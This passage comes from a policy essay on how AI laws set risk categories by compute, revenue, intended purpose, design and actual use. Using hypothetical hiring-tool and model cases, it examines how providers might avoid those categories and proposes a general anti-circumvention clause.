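A fixed set of tests stops a developer from choosing the ones that suit it, but the tests have to be replaced regularly. The proposal's benchmarks include MATH and HumanEval, on which leading models now score so highly that the results barely distinguish them. The authority's choice of reference model is also partly political, since a weaker reference would cover more companies.

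It also matters who runs the tests, because a model's measured ability can understate what it can do. Developers know their models best but have an interest in the result. The Commission can evaluate models itself, even before release, under enforcement powers it gained in August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But its capacity is limited, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Outside evaluators could do more of the work, though the Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that their methods might at first be inconsistent.

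The Commission has too few staff to test every model thoroughly, so it makes sense to use compute to select models for closer examination and capability to decide the disputed cases. The Act already does roughly this above 10²⁵ operations. To cover Case D, it could require developers somewhat below that threshold, for instance from 3 × 10²⁴ operations, to submit a much shorter notification with a standard set of test results. Some developers would then stay below the lower threshold, but they would have to give up much more compute to avoid only a little paperwork.

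### California, New York and the size of the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is also a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

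New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally based it on spending as well as compute, defining a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Amendments then brought the law closer to California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists several other laws and proposals that rely on development costs or compute.

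A revenue condition protects universities and small companies from duties they could hardly afford. It can also miss a dangerous developer, because the risk may come from what a company builds rather than how much it sells. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors and trains a leading model before selling anything has no revenue, so it would not be a large frontier developer under California law.

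In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that regulation should focus mainly on companies. A law would identify the large developers at the frontier, for example by their total spending on AI research and development, and then regulate how those companies behave. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training methods change too fast for a definition based on individual models to last, and that many of the risks come from the company as a whole, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release.

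This approach removes much of the incentive for bunching. A company that is already covered because it spends billions a year gains nothing by ending one training run a few days early. Spending is also awkward to understate, because the company has to justify it to investors and report it in its accounts, and large technology companies usually want to be seen to invest heavily in AI. What a developer tells investors can help regulators check what it tells them, much as sales materials help them check a system's stated intended purpose.

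One objection is that a company's size is a poor guide to risk. A large company may spend heavily on harmless translation software, while a small one distils a powerful model for a few million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that their proposal concerns frontier risks, and that reaching the frontier still takes great resources. That seems right for the first model to gain a dangerous ability, but less so for the cheaper copies that follow.

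Companies can also relabel their spending, for example by recording AI research as cloud maintenance. They could also set up a separate company for the research, which is why definitions usually include affiliates. Even a perfect list of companies would not settle which of their products need which safeguards. California partly addresses this by applying the heaviest duties only to large companies with powerful models. Combining the two conditions targets the duties better than either condition alone, but as with the first chip rule, a developer can escape by failing whichever condition is easier to fail.

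### Cases A to D

Case D is the only one of the four that these thresholds were designed for. Its developer counted its compute correctly and stayed below the threshold, so it has no duty to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model, and it can normally ask for technical documents that include the compute used. If the developer has claimed the open-source exemption, it may not have to keep those documents, but anyone can download the model and test it.

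Whether the Commission designates Case D's model would depend on which models it matches. It is as capable as some models that crossed the Act's compute threshold, but by the end of 2026 a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations may be far behind the most advanced. If so, the Act may be treating Case D's model correctly and the larger model too strictly, and the larger model's developer should use its right to rebut the presumption. If Case D's model matches the leaders, the Commission has good grounds to designate it. Under the American laws, the model is far below the compute threshold, and its developer would be covered only if it had also trained a larger model, such as the parent it used for distillation.

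The thresholds offer very little protection in the hiring cases. The general assistant in Case B may run on a model above 10²⁵, in which case the model's developer must assess systemic risks, but that duty does not give a rejected applicant a human review. SB 53 is even less relevant, since it defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A threshold based on use would be a little more relevant. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, partly because a bias matters more when it affects many people. But the measure would count users of all kinds, and a CV-ranker with forty corporate customers could rank a million applicants without reaching the threshold.

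The "document organiser" in Case A and the modules in Case C may not need a large model. A ranking program with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, less than a millionth of the European threshold. The combined compute of all three modules in Case C would still be far below it. If a legislature lowered the threshold enough to include them, it would also include many spam filters and translation tools. A weak model can still determine who gets a job, and it may harm applicants more than a strong one would because it misreads more of their CVs.

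## Classifying by foreseeable use, consequence and actual use

A system that ranks CVs needs very little computing power, so a threshold set for powerful models won't cover it, and a test of intended purpose depends on documents the provider writes. Drafters can still classify systems by use but rely on other evidence, such as a system's design, the harm it causes when it fails, or how customers use it. EU law already does some of this, most clearly in a recent ban.

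### The ban on systems that generate sexual images

The European Union's AI Omnibus added two practices to the AI Act's list of prohibitions. One concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

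A provider can break the ban in two ways. Under the purpose limb, it may not market a system whose intended purpose is to generate such material. Under the design limb, it may not market a system with any other purpose if

- the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and
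- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Suppose a company sells an app that removes clothing from photographs and calls it a "virtual fitting room". An inspector relying on the purpose limb would have to show that this description was a pretence. The inspector can apply the design limb by uploading a clothed photograph of a volunteer several times and looking at the results, which do not depend on what the app is called.

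The word "reproducible" protects a provider whose system once produced a banned image that nobody can produce again. Banned material that appears in 400 of 1,000 attempts is clearly reproducible, but 3 in 1,000 is harder to judge because the Act sets no minimum rate. At that rate, a user who tries 500 times has about a 78% chance of getting at least one banned image. The Commission may clarify this in its guidelines on the ban. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027.

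### What the safeguards condition does

Without the safeguards condition, the ban could cover almost any good image generator, because a model that can draw realistic people can usually draw them naked. The preamble states that the ban should not stop providers from developing this capability. A provider can therefore keep such a model on the market if it controls what users can generate with it.

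The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and restricting usage. The Act requires technical measures, so a usage restriction in the terms of service would not be enough alone. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

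Escaping a purpose test may take only a new brochure, but escaping the design limb takes a working filter.

The "reasonable and adequate" standard creates some uncertainty because what it requires will change as filters improve. Small firms that build apps on somebody else's model may also struggle to meet it alone. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that limits on prohibited content work more reliably in the underlying model than as overlapping safeguards added by each downstream developer.

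Providers can still look for gaps in the wording. One company could publish an image model with good safeguards while another offers a small file that removes them. If users can install the file with one click, the modification hardly seems significant, but the Act does not define the term. Developers of openly released systems also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, and the preamble requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system.

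For deployers, the ban depends on purpose alone. A purpose test works much better for deployers than for providers, because someone who uploads a neighbour's photograph and asks for a nude version has shown their purpose in the request. A deployer does not break the ban by using a poorly protected system for lawful pictures or by accidentally generating a banned image.

### Safety components

The Omnibus treats safety components of regulated products differently. An AI component of a lift or a gas boiler can be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires an outside check. It counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

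Recital 7 of the Omnibus describes the safety function as an intended purpose "determined by the provider". Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation and convenience. On their own, these two provisions would give manufacturers a reason to call a safety device a convenience feature. Article 6(1b) prevents much of this by bringing back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

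In draft guidelines published before the Omnibus became law, the European Commission compared the test based on a component's purpose with the test based on the consequence of its failure. It rated the provider's control over the result as high under the purpose test and lower under the consequence test. The main evidence for the purpose test is instructions and promotional materials, while for the consequence test it is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail.

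| Component | Provider's aim | Possible result of failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burner control in a gas appliance | Energy efficiency | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes, if the appliance's design allows this |
| Door timing in a lift | Efficient operation | Injury | Likely |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better user experience | Collision | Likely |
| Heating scheduler | Lower energy use | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
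| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertainment | No safety hazard | No |

Failure includes wrong outputs, delays and gradual loss of performance as well as breakdowns, but the danger must be more than theoretical. A manufacturer could still write an optimistic analysis of what happens when its component fails, but an outside engineer can repeat that analysis more easily than check a claim about what the manufacturer intended. The test also gives manufacturers a reason to design safer products. If a mechanical valve cuts off the gas whenever the burner control makes a dangerous mistake, the household is safer and the control may no longer be a safety component.

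The override's wording leaves a small gap. The general definition mentions danger to persons or property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so the maker of a convenience feature whose failure could destroy property without hurting anyone might argue that the exclusion still applies.

The test has a more serious limit when copied into hiring law. A faulty lift door injures people because it fails, but a CV-ranker can harm applicants while working exactly as designed, for example by reproducing an employer's past preference for people without career breaks. A consequence test for hiring would have to cover the effects of normal operation, which depend partly on how recruiters use the ranking. The override therefore corrects most of the reliance on purpose for physical products but is only a partial model for Annex III.

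### When a customer changes the purpose

The AI Act takes some account of actual use. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, advises companies to anticipate which changes will have this effect.

Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the original company then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". It must still help the new provider, including by disclosing the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, but none of this duty applies if the company has clearly ruled out changes that would make the system high-risk.

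Under Article 25, a use can be regulated even if the original provider did not intend it. But the duties fall on the customer, which usually knows much less about the system. Suppose 500 employers use a general assistant to screen applicants, although its provider has consistently excluded hiring. Each employer could become a provider and have to document a system it did not build. If this costs each employer €40,000, together they would spend €20 million, largely on repeating the same work. Many would probably never realise that they had become providers.

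Gardhouse and colleagues regard the duty to cooperate as a partial answer to this gap in knowledge. The exclusion statement removes this help when the customer may need it most. The statement has a fair purpose, since a company that sells recipe software should not have to open its files to a bank that decides to score borrowers with the software. But it also protects a company that knows thousands of its customers ignore the exclusion and willingly keeps them as subscribers.

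A drafter could distinguish between these companies by borrowing the safeguards condition from the image ban. A statement excluding a use would then release a provider from its duty to cooperate only if the provider also took reasonable technical steps to prevent that use. The recipe company would have little to do, because its software isn't much use to a bank. The assistant's provider would have to block some requests or help the employers comply.

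It is also unclear when a customer has "modified" a system's intended purpose, since a customer cannot rewrite the provider's manual. Presumably the customer's own plan for the system replaces the purpose the provider stated. But one manager pasting in thirty CVs may not be enough to count as a modification, and the company may have to adopt the practice more generally. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

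The article gives employers a reason to expose a misleading description. An employer that used a product exactly as the salesperson demonstrated it can argue that it changed nothing, so the seller is still the provider. A recording of the demonstration could save the employer a lot of paperwork and would give the authority evidence it might not otherwise find.

### Drug pipes and taxi rides

Courts have already dealt with sellers who disclaim a product's obvious use. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court considered an Iowa shop that sold pipes, scales and substances for diluting drugs. Federal law defined drug paraphernalia as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court read this as an objective test, in which "designed for use" referred to an item's characteristics and "primarily intended" to its likely use rather than the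 seller's state of mind.

Some items, such as bongs, qualified as drug paraphernalia by their design because they had no other realistic use. Scales and razor blades were harder to classify because people buy them for many lawful reasons, so the statute allowed courts to consider the instructions, the advertising, how the shop displayed the item, its share of the shop's sales and its legitimate uses in the community. A drafter could use almost the same list for AI systems.

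The Court treated the seller's knowledge as relevant only to criminal guilt. Prosecutors had to prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the items with drugs, but not what it knew about any particular customer. AI law could likewise classify a system by its likely use and reserve the heaviest fines for providers that knew about that use.

A more recent British law has similar wording. *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, a section not yet in force in July 2026, makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating such images. This wording fits a purpose-built generator well, but it fits less well when a general image model can produce the same material because its developer never added a filter. The design limb of the EU ban covers the second case.

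The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach to services in *Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain* (2017). An association of Barcelona taxi drivers had sued Uber, whose app connected passengers with non-professional drivers using their own cars. Uber presented itself as an intermediary, which would have given it some protection from national licensing rules. The court held that the app was an integral part of an overall service whose main component was transport. Without the app, the drivers would not have offered the rides. Uber also had decisive influence over the conditions of the service, since it set the maximum fare, collected the money and could exclude drivers.

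In later cases the court found that Airbnb and a Romanian taxi app were intermediaries, largely because they had less control over the underlying service. A company can therefore escape this kind of test by giving up control, but that may mean giving up part of its business. For hiring software, comparable signs of control would include ready-made scoring criteria, templates for recruiters and a price for each applicant screened. A company that offers all of these is supplying more than a general text tool, even if it describes its product as one.

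### The objection that almost every use is foreseeable

The main objection to a test of foreseeable use is that it would cover nearly every general-purpose system. An assistant can draft a eulogy, plan a diet or rank job applicants, and its developer can foresee all of these uses. Suppose each customer has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying a particular high-risk use. With 3,000 customers, the chance that at least one will do so is

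1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A category that includes every system with a foreseeable high-risk use would include almost every successful general product. DLA Piper makes a related complaint about the Commission's draft guidelines, saying that their presumption against broadly marketed systems may set a high bar for providers.

The image ban largely avoids this problem because it concerns a narrow kind of output that software can often recognise and that few users have a lawful reason to want. Hiring is harder. A job-seeker may submit her own CV with a job advertisement to ask how well they match, and a recruiter may submit the same two documents to decide whether to reject her. An assistant that refused both requests would deny help to the people the hiring category protects. If it refused only requests to compare several applicants, a recruiter could submit the applicants one at a time.

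One possible limit is to require that a use be likely or common, as the Supreme Court did with drug paraphernalia. A drafter would then have to choose whether to measure the share of customers or the number of people affected. In this invented example, each employer screens 200 applicants a year.

| Product | Customers | Share that screen applicants | Applicants screened a year |
|---|---|---|---|
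| "Document organiser" | 200 | 95% | 38,000 |
| General assistant | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 1,000,000 |

A rule that covers products used mainly for hiring would include the organiser but miss the assistant, which affects far more people. A threshold of 100,000 applicants would include the assistant but miss the organiser. The law could cover any product that meets either condition, so that a provider could not escape by adding harmless customers or by keeping a specialised product small.

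Providers would need a way to measure how their systems are used. Reading customers' requests would intrude on their privacy, and a developer that lets people run a model on their own computers may not see any requests. A provider that hosts its system could sample requests automatically and report only totals. If duties began only when a provider knew about a use, it would have a reason not to look. It therefore seems better to hold providers responsible for uses they would have found through a reasonable inquiry.

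The duties could also increase with evidence of high-risk use. A provider might have to add basic safeguards when a high-risk use is foreseeable, and meet the full requirements only once that use becomes common, with six months' notice to prepare. This would spare many general products from duties designed for recruitment software. But some systems would screen applicants before their providers had to meet the full requirements, so specialised tools should still have to meet them from the day they go on sale.

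### Cases A to D

The "document organiser" in Case A is the easiest to classify by its design. An inspector can give it ten CVs and a job advertisement and get a ranking every time, and using it for anything except recruitment would be contrived. Under Article 25 as it stands, however, its provider could try to use the false label against its customers by claiming that they changed the purpose of an ordinary organiser. The customers would answer that they use the tool as the company built it, but this defence works only if the authority may consider the design.

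If the company in Case B stopped its sales demonstrations and consistently excluded hiring, Article 25 could shift the provider's duties to the employers, and the exclusion could spare the company from having to help them. Under a design test with a safeguards condition, the company would also have to make the exclusion work, for instance by making the assistant refuse to rank batches of applicants. A threshold based on actual use would cover the assistant if enough employers got around the refusals.

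The three modules in Case C resemble Uber's app and its drivers. Extracting qualifications from a CV has many uses, so an authority that applied a test of likely use to that module alone might miss it. But the company designed the module's output to feed the scoring module, whose scores feed the shortlist. Under the court's reasoning in *Elite Taxi*, extraction would be an integral part of a service whose main component is selecting applicants.

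These tests add little in Case D. The concern there is the general capability of a model trained to just below the compute threshold, and almost any use of such a model is foreseeable. Evidence of actual use could show that the model is widely used, but only after its release. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot see most of that use or add safeguards to the copies already in circulation.

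## General anti-circumvention clauses

A developer can often find a gap in a risk category, whether the category depends on a stated purpose or on a number of arithmetic operations. Legislators can close these gaps one at a time or add a general clause that covers forms of avoidance they have not foreseen. The best-known examples are the general anti-avoidance rules in tax law. Laws on AI and online platforms contain some similar clauses, but most are much narrower.

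### The parts of a clause

An anti-circumvention clause applies only to arrangements, such as a choice of words, a design or a company structure, that bring a regulatory advantage. In AI law, that advantage is usually a lighter risk category. Since companies are allowed to plan around the law, the clause also needs a test that separates abuse from ordinary planning. The test can depend on the company's motive, the arrangement's effect or both. It refers to the law's purpose, because otherwise every company outside a category would be suspect. The clause also needs a consequence, such as a fine or a move to the heavier category.

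A general anti-circumvention clause bans any arrangement that defeats the law's purpose, while a specific rule bans one way of avoiding the law, such as dividing a product. The general clause covers far more, but a company will find it harder to tell in advance what it may do.

### Article 80 of the AI Act

Article 80 is the provision of the AI Act that looks most like a general anti-circumvention clause. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider wrongly exempted it under the Article 6(3) filter. If the system proves to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance within a set period, and the provider faces a fine if it fails to do so. Under paragraph 7, a provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent"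 the high-risk requirements. This fine does not depend on a missed deadline, so the provider may not get a chance to comply first.

The procedure starts only when a provider has used the filter. The company in Case A, which sells a CV-ranker as a "document organiser", denies that its tool is for hiring at all, so it never claimed that the tool did a minor task in hiring. An authority could argue that the procedure still applies, because the article's title refers more broadly to systems that providers classify as non-high-risk "in application of Annex III", but paragraph 1 mentions only the filter. If the authority proved the hiring purpose by other means, it could still fine the company for neglecting the ordinary duties of a high-risk provider. Even so, it is odd that the special procedure applies to a provider that admits its tool has a listed use but not to one that conceals it.

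Article 80 also covers only classifications that are wrong under the existing rules. A provider that adjusts its system until it actually meets a condition of the filter has not misclassified it, however artificial the adjustment. In tax law terms, the article covers error and evasion but hardly any avoidance. The AI Omnibus did not amend Article 80, and authorities will have little occasion to use it before the duties for listed uses start in December 2027.

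### Split systems and outsourced work

The European Commission addresses splitting in paragraphs 75 and 76 of its draft guidelines. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system. A module that would qualify for the filter on its own loses the exemption when the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer might use one agent to collect applications, another to check references and a third to book interviews with the remaining applicants. The agents would count as one system if their provider intended them to select applicants together.

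This rule settles most of Case C. The Commission would classify the extraction, scoring and shortlisting modules as one high-risk system without asking why the company had divided it. The extraction module could keep its exemption only if it were "genuinely separable" and did not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence an individual case. It feeds the scores, so it would fail the second condition even if the company could show that it was separable.

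That condition could be too strict for independent suppliers. Suppose a small firm sells a program that turns scanned pages into text, and a recruitment company builds it into a ranking tool. The ranking uses the text, even though the small firm has no part in selecting anyone. A sensible authority would place the duties on whoever assembled the ranking tool, but the draft could be clearer about this.

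A provider might also try to escape a category by selling only to a public authority's contractors, but the words "or on their behalf" in Annex III prevent this. Under paragraphs 79 to 81, a private firm acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated an activity to it or asked for its support in specific cases, but not if the firm acts voluntarily or to meet its own legal obligations. The Commission's example is an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. Its system does not fall under the law enforcement heading, although the police may benefit from the results. A government could therefore keep such a tool out of the category by imposing a duty on private firms instead of delegating the work to them.

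A comparable rule applies to companies outside the EU. Yew and colleagues quote a recital under which the Act covers foreign providers whose output is intended for use in the EU, "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". They doubt that this rule would catch a firm that lets only a human's decision reach the EU.

### One App Store or five?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law on large online platforms, contains a broader provision. The law places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. The European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) lists the thresholds for presuming that a company is a gatekeeper. These include having a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company with 60 million users might try to avoid gatekeeper status by presenting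 its service as two services with 30 million users each.

Article 13(1) of the DMA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 5 - 15)*, forbids companies to split services "in order to circumvent" these thresholds. Under the same provision, the Commission can still designate such a company as a gatekeeper, so the split fails even if nobody imposes a fine. Article 13(4) is much wider. It forbids a gatekeeper to engage in any behaviour, whether contractual, commercial, technical or otherwise, that undermines effective compliance with its main duties. This general clause does not mention motive. But it binds only companies that are already gatekeepers, so it protects those duties without preventing other companies from avoiding gatekeeper status.

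Apple told the European Commission that it ran five app stores, one each for iPhones, iPads, Mac computers, Apple TVs and Apple Watches, and that only the iPhone store met the DMA's thresholds. It argued that people used the stores differently and that developers designed apps for particular devices. The Commission treated the five stores as one service, citing Article 13(1) among the rules that guided its decision.

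The General Court (2026), the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld this decision in July. It held that the differences between the five stores concerned the devices, and that all five had the same purpose of connecting developers with users. The Commission had also relied on the similar rules and tools that Apple applied across the stores, and on Apple publications that presented them as a single service. The judges mentioned Article 13 as a reason the Commission may consider every relevant factor when it decides whether several services are really one. They did not find that Apple had tried to circumvent the law. The press release *Digital services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) notes that an appeal on points of law was possible.

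The Commission had accepted that Apple's operating systems were separate services on each device, because the DMA defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls. The DMA's definition of an app store does not mention the device. Apple's motives were the same in both disputes, so the different outcomes came from the legal definitions. A legislator who defines an AI category by function may therefore need an anti-circumvention clause less often.

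Article 13(4) is harder to apply, since many ordinary business decisions could "undermine" a duty. *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023) proposes a three-step test. An authority establishes what market effect the duty is meant to achieve or avoid, then examines the effect of the suspicious practice, and finally decides whether the two are equivalent in light of the duty's aims. For example, the DMA forbids platforms to stop sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. A booking site might remove this restriction from its contracts but move every hotel that charges less on its own website to the bottom of its search results. If hotels then stop offering lower prices on their own websites, the practice has much the same effect as the forbidden contract term.

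Franck and Peitz accept that their test is less useful for duties that protect rights such as privacy, where the outcome is not mainly economic. The same is true of hiring categories, so an authority would have to compare effects on applicants rather than on prices. They also argue that Article 13(4) cannot be used against a company that completely redesigns its business model, because doing so would exceed the powers the legislature delegated. An AI clause needs a similar limit to protect real redesigns.

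### Corporate structure

A company can split itself into subsidiaries instead of splitting its product. One subsidiary could train a powerful model and earn nothing, while another sold access to it. If the law measured each subsidiary separately, the first might be too small to regulate, and the second would have developed no model.

Amended versions of California's *SB 1047*, a bill on powerful AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed circumvention through liability. Courts would have had to disregard the formal separation between affiliated companies if the companies had both purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and thereby frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages. This would have helped the state collect money from a group of companies, but it would not have changed which models the bill covered.

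California's SB 53 avoids the question of motive by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The EU's AI Omnibus uses a similar technique. The EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same "undertaking", even if separate providers within it developed the system and the model. Moving them into different subsidiaries therefore does not change the supervisor. The preamble justifies the rule on grounds of coherence rather than preventing avoidance, and the rule does not affect a system's risk category.

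| Provision | Move it covers | Does motive matter? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 80(7) | Misusing the filter | Yes | Specific |
| Draft guidelines, paragraphs 75–76 | Splitting a system | No | Specific |
| "On behalf of" in Annex III | Selling to contractors instead of authorities | No | Specific |
| DMA, Article 13(1) | Splitting a service to stay below thresholds | Yes, in its wording | Specific |
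| DMA, Article 13(4) | Any behaviour that undermines a gatekeeper's duties | No | General |
| SB 1047, amended versions | Company structures that limit liability | Yes, together with effect | Specific |
| SB 53 and the AI Omnibus | Spreading an activity across affiliates | No | Specific |

None of these provisions is a general anti-circumvention clause for the boundaries of AI risk categories. Yew and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, technical standards and independent risk assessments, but not a general clause. Their measures would close many known gaps, but each requires someone to notice the gap first.

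### A model clause

A general clause for AI categories could read as follows.

1. This clause applies when a provider's wording, design, division of a product or company structure puts a system in a lighter category.
2. The authority may move the system to a heavier category if it does substantially the same work, with similar effects on people, as systems in that category, and the arrangement does not meaningfully reduce the risk that the category is meant to control.
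3. The authority must rely on the purpose that the legislature has stated for the category. If people could reasonably disagree about whether the arrangement defeats that purpose, the system stays where it is.
4. The heavier duties begin after the decision, once the provider has had a reasonable time to prepare.
5. The authority may fine the provider under this clause only if it proves that the provider meant to escape the heavier duties and withheld or misstated relevant facts.

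The first paragraph covers all four test cases and much innocent conduct, so identifying circumvention depends mostly on the second. It requires comparing the system with others already in the heavier category. This avoids the main obstacle to applying tax doctrines to Case D, which was having to guess what the provider would have built if the law had been different.

In Case A, the authority would compare the "document organiser" with a product sold openly as a CV-ranker. Both do the same work, and the different name does not protect anyone, so the authority could reclassify the organiser without proving what the provider intended. In Case C, it would compare the set of modules with a complete recruitment system. If the company also sold the extraction module alone to archives, that version would stay outside the category.

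In Case B, the general assistant is already high-risk while the sales staff demonstrate it screening applicants, so the clause matters only if the company stops the demonstrations and excludes hiring in all its documents. The assistant could still do the same work as one sold for recruitment, but so can nearly every other general assistant, and the authority can't reclassify them all. It would need evidence that employers use this one for screening on a large scale. Even then, the company could keep the lighter category by making the assistant reliably refuse screening requests, because that would reduce the risk.

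In Case D, stopping just below the compute threshold did not make the model safer, so the result depends on whether the legislature has said that the threshold is a proxy for capability or is meant to provide certainty. Either way, the clause would add little here, because the Commission can already designate such a model.

Under the fifth paragraph, the provider in Case A risks a fine if it left the job advertisement out of its description of the tool's inputs. The company in Case C risks one if it told the authority that customers use its modules separately. The developer in Case D would not be fined, because it reported its compute accurately.

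### Motive or effect

An authority needs evidence of why a company acted, such as emails, minutes or the timing of a change, to apply a motive test, and evidence of what the system does and to whom to apply an effect test. The two tests also lead to different errors.

Suppose an authority reviews 100 recruitment products that fall just outside the high-risk category. Sixty are as risky as the products inside it. The providers of 40 of these avoided the category deliberately, and the providers of the other 20 misread the law. The remaining 40 products became much safer when their providers removed features to escape the category. The authority finds written proof of motive for only 10 of the 40 risky products whose providers acted deliberately, since those providers had reason to be discreet. It finds proof for 20 of the 40 safer products, whose providers had nothing to hide. Its judgements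 of risk are right 90% of the time.

| Test | Risky products caught | Safer products wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Motive alone | 10 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Effect alone | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
| Both together | 9 of 60 | 2 of 40 |

On these invented figures, a motive test mostly catches companies that did what the legislature wanted and recorded their reasons. Laws therefore rarely use motive alone, and Article 80(7) also requires a wrong classification. The effect test does much better, but 18 of the 54 products it catches come from providers that made an honest mistake. Reclassifying those products is right, because applicants face the same risk whatever the provider was thinking, but fining the providers would be harsh. The model clause therefore bases the category on effect and uses intent only to decide the fine.

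The result depends on how well the authority can judge risk. If its judgements were right only 70% of the time, the effect test would catch 42 of the risky products and 12 of the safer ones. The authority could limit these errors by comparing things it can observe, such as the inputs a system takes, the form of its output and the number of people it affects.

### Can companies foresee how the clause applies?

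Opponents of general clauses argue that a fine is a punishment, so the law must let companies foresee which conduct leads to one. A general clause covers conduct that the legislature itself did not foresee, so companies can hardly be expected to foresee it. They conclude that authorities should not fine anyone under such a clause.

The premise about punishment is sound, and European human rights law contains the same principle, but the premise about foresight is too strong. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager challenged his conviction for selling products, including vitamin C, that French law reserved for pharmacies, arguing that the legal definition of a medicinal product was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that a law can be foreseeable even if people must take legal advice to understand it, particularly when they act in the course of their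 profession. An AI provider is in a similar position. The model clause also allows a fine only if the provider has withheld facts, and the provider knows better than anyone whether it has.

The conclusion applies only to fines. An authority can reclassify a system without punishing its provider, much as Article 80 lets an honest provider correct its mistake. The heavier duties can still be expensive. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance, and a company may object that reclassification is then little different from a fine. But competitors that described similar products accurately have to pay the same costs, and the company has no obvious claim to an exemption.

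### Overreach and the burden on small firms

A regulator may also use a general clause to widen categories that the legislature deliberately kept narrow, and a court may take years to correct it. Procedural limits can reduce this risk. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the law, and must publish the decision. The Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The preamble also says that the AI Office may not avoid specific limits on a power by relying on a related general power. These safeguards apply only to the AI Office, so a law that let national authorities use a general clause would need equivalent safeguards for them.

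An advisory panel would be a further check. The British tax authority must consult one before it uses the general anti-abuse rule, and an AI authority could likewise consult a panel that included engineers, recruiters and representatives of job applicants. The panel's published opinions would gradually show companies what counts as circumvention. The authority should be free to disagree if it gives reasons, because otherwise the panel would in effect be making the regulator's decisions.

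Small firms have a stronger complaint, since uncertainty costs them proportionately more. If a legal opinion on the clause costs €20,000, a start-up with €400,000 in revenue will spend 5% of it on the opinion, while a company with €500 million will spend 0.004%. The panel could offer small firms a free opinion before launch, and a firm that followed it would be safe from fines. This protection would have to depend on full disclosure, or firms would describe their systems to the panel as favourably as they could. The Omnibus provides a useful precedent, since it lets the AI Office close a case by accepting binding commitments from a company but reopen it if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

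Advance opinions take time, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits. The law could set a 60-day deadline and rule out fines for any period when the panel is late. Some mislabelled systems would reach the market in the meantime, but the authority could still reclassify them.

### When the purpose is disputed

A general clause works only if the authority can say what a category is for. The AI Act aims both to protect people's rights and to promote innovation, so a provider can usually argue that a lighter category serves one of those aims. Officials could likewise cite only the aim that supports a stricter category.

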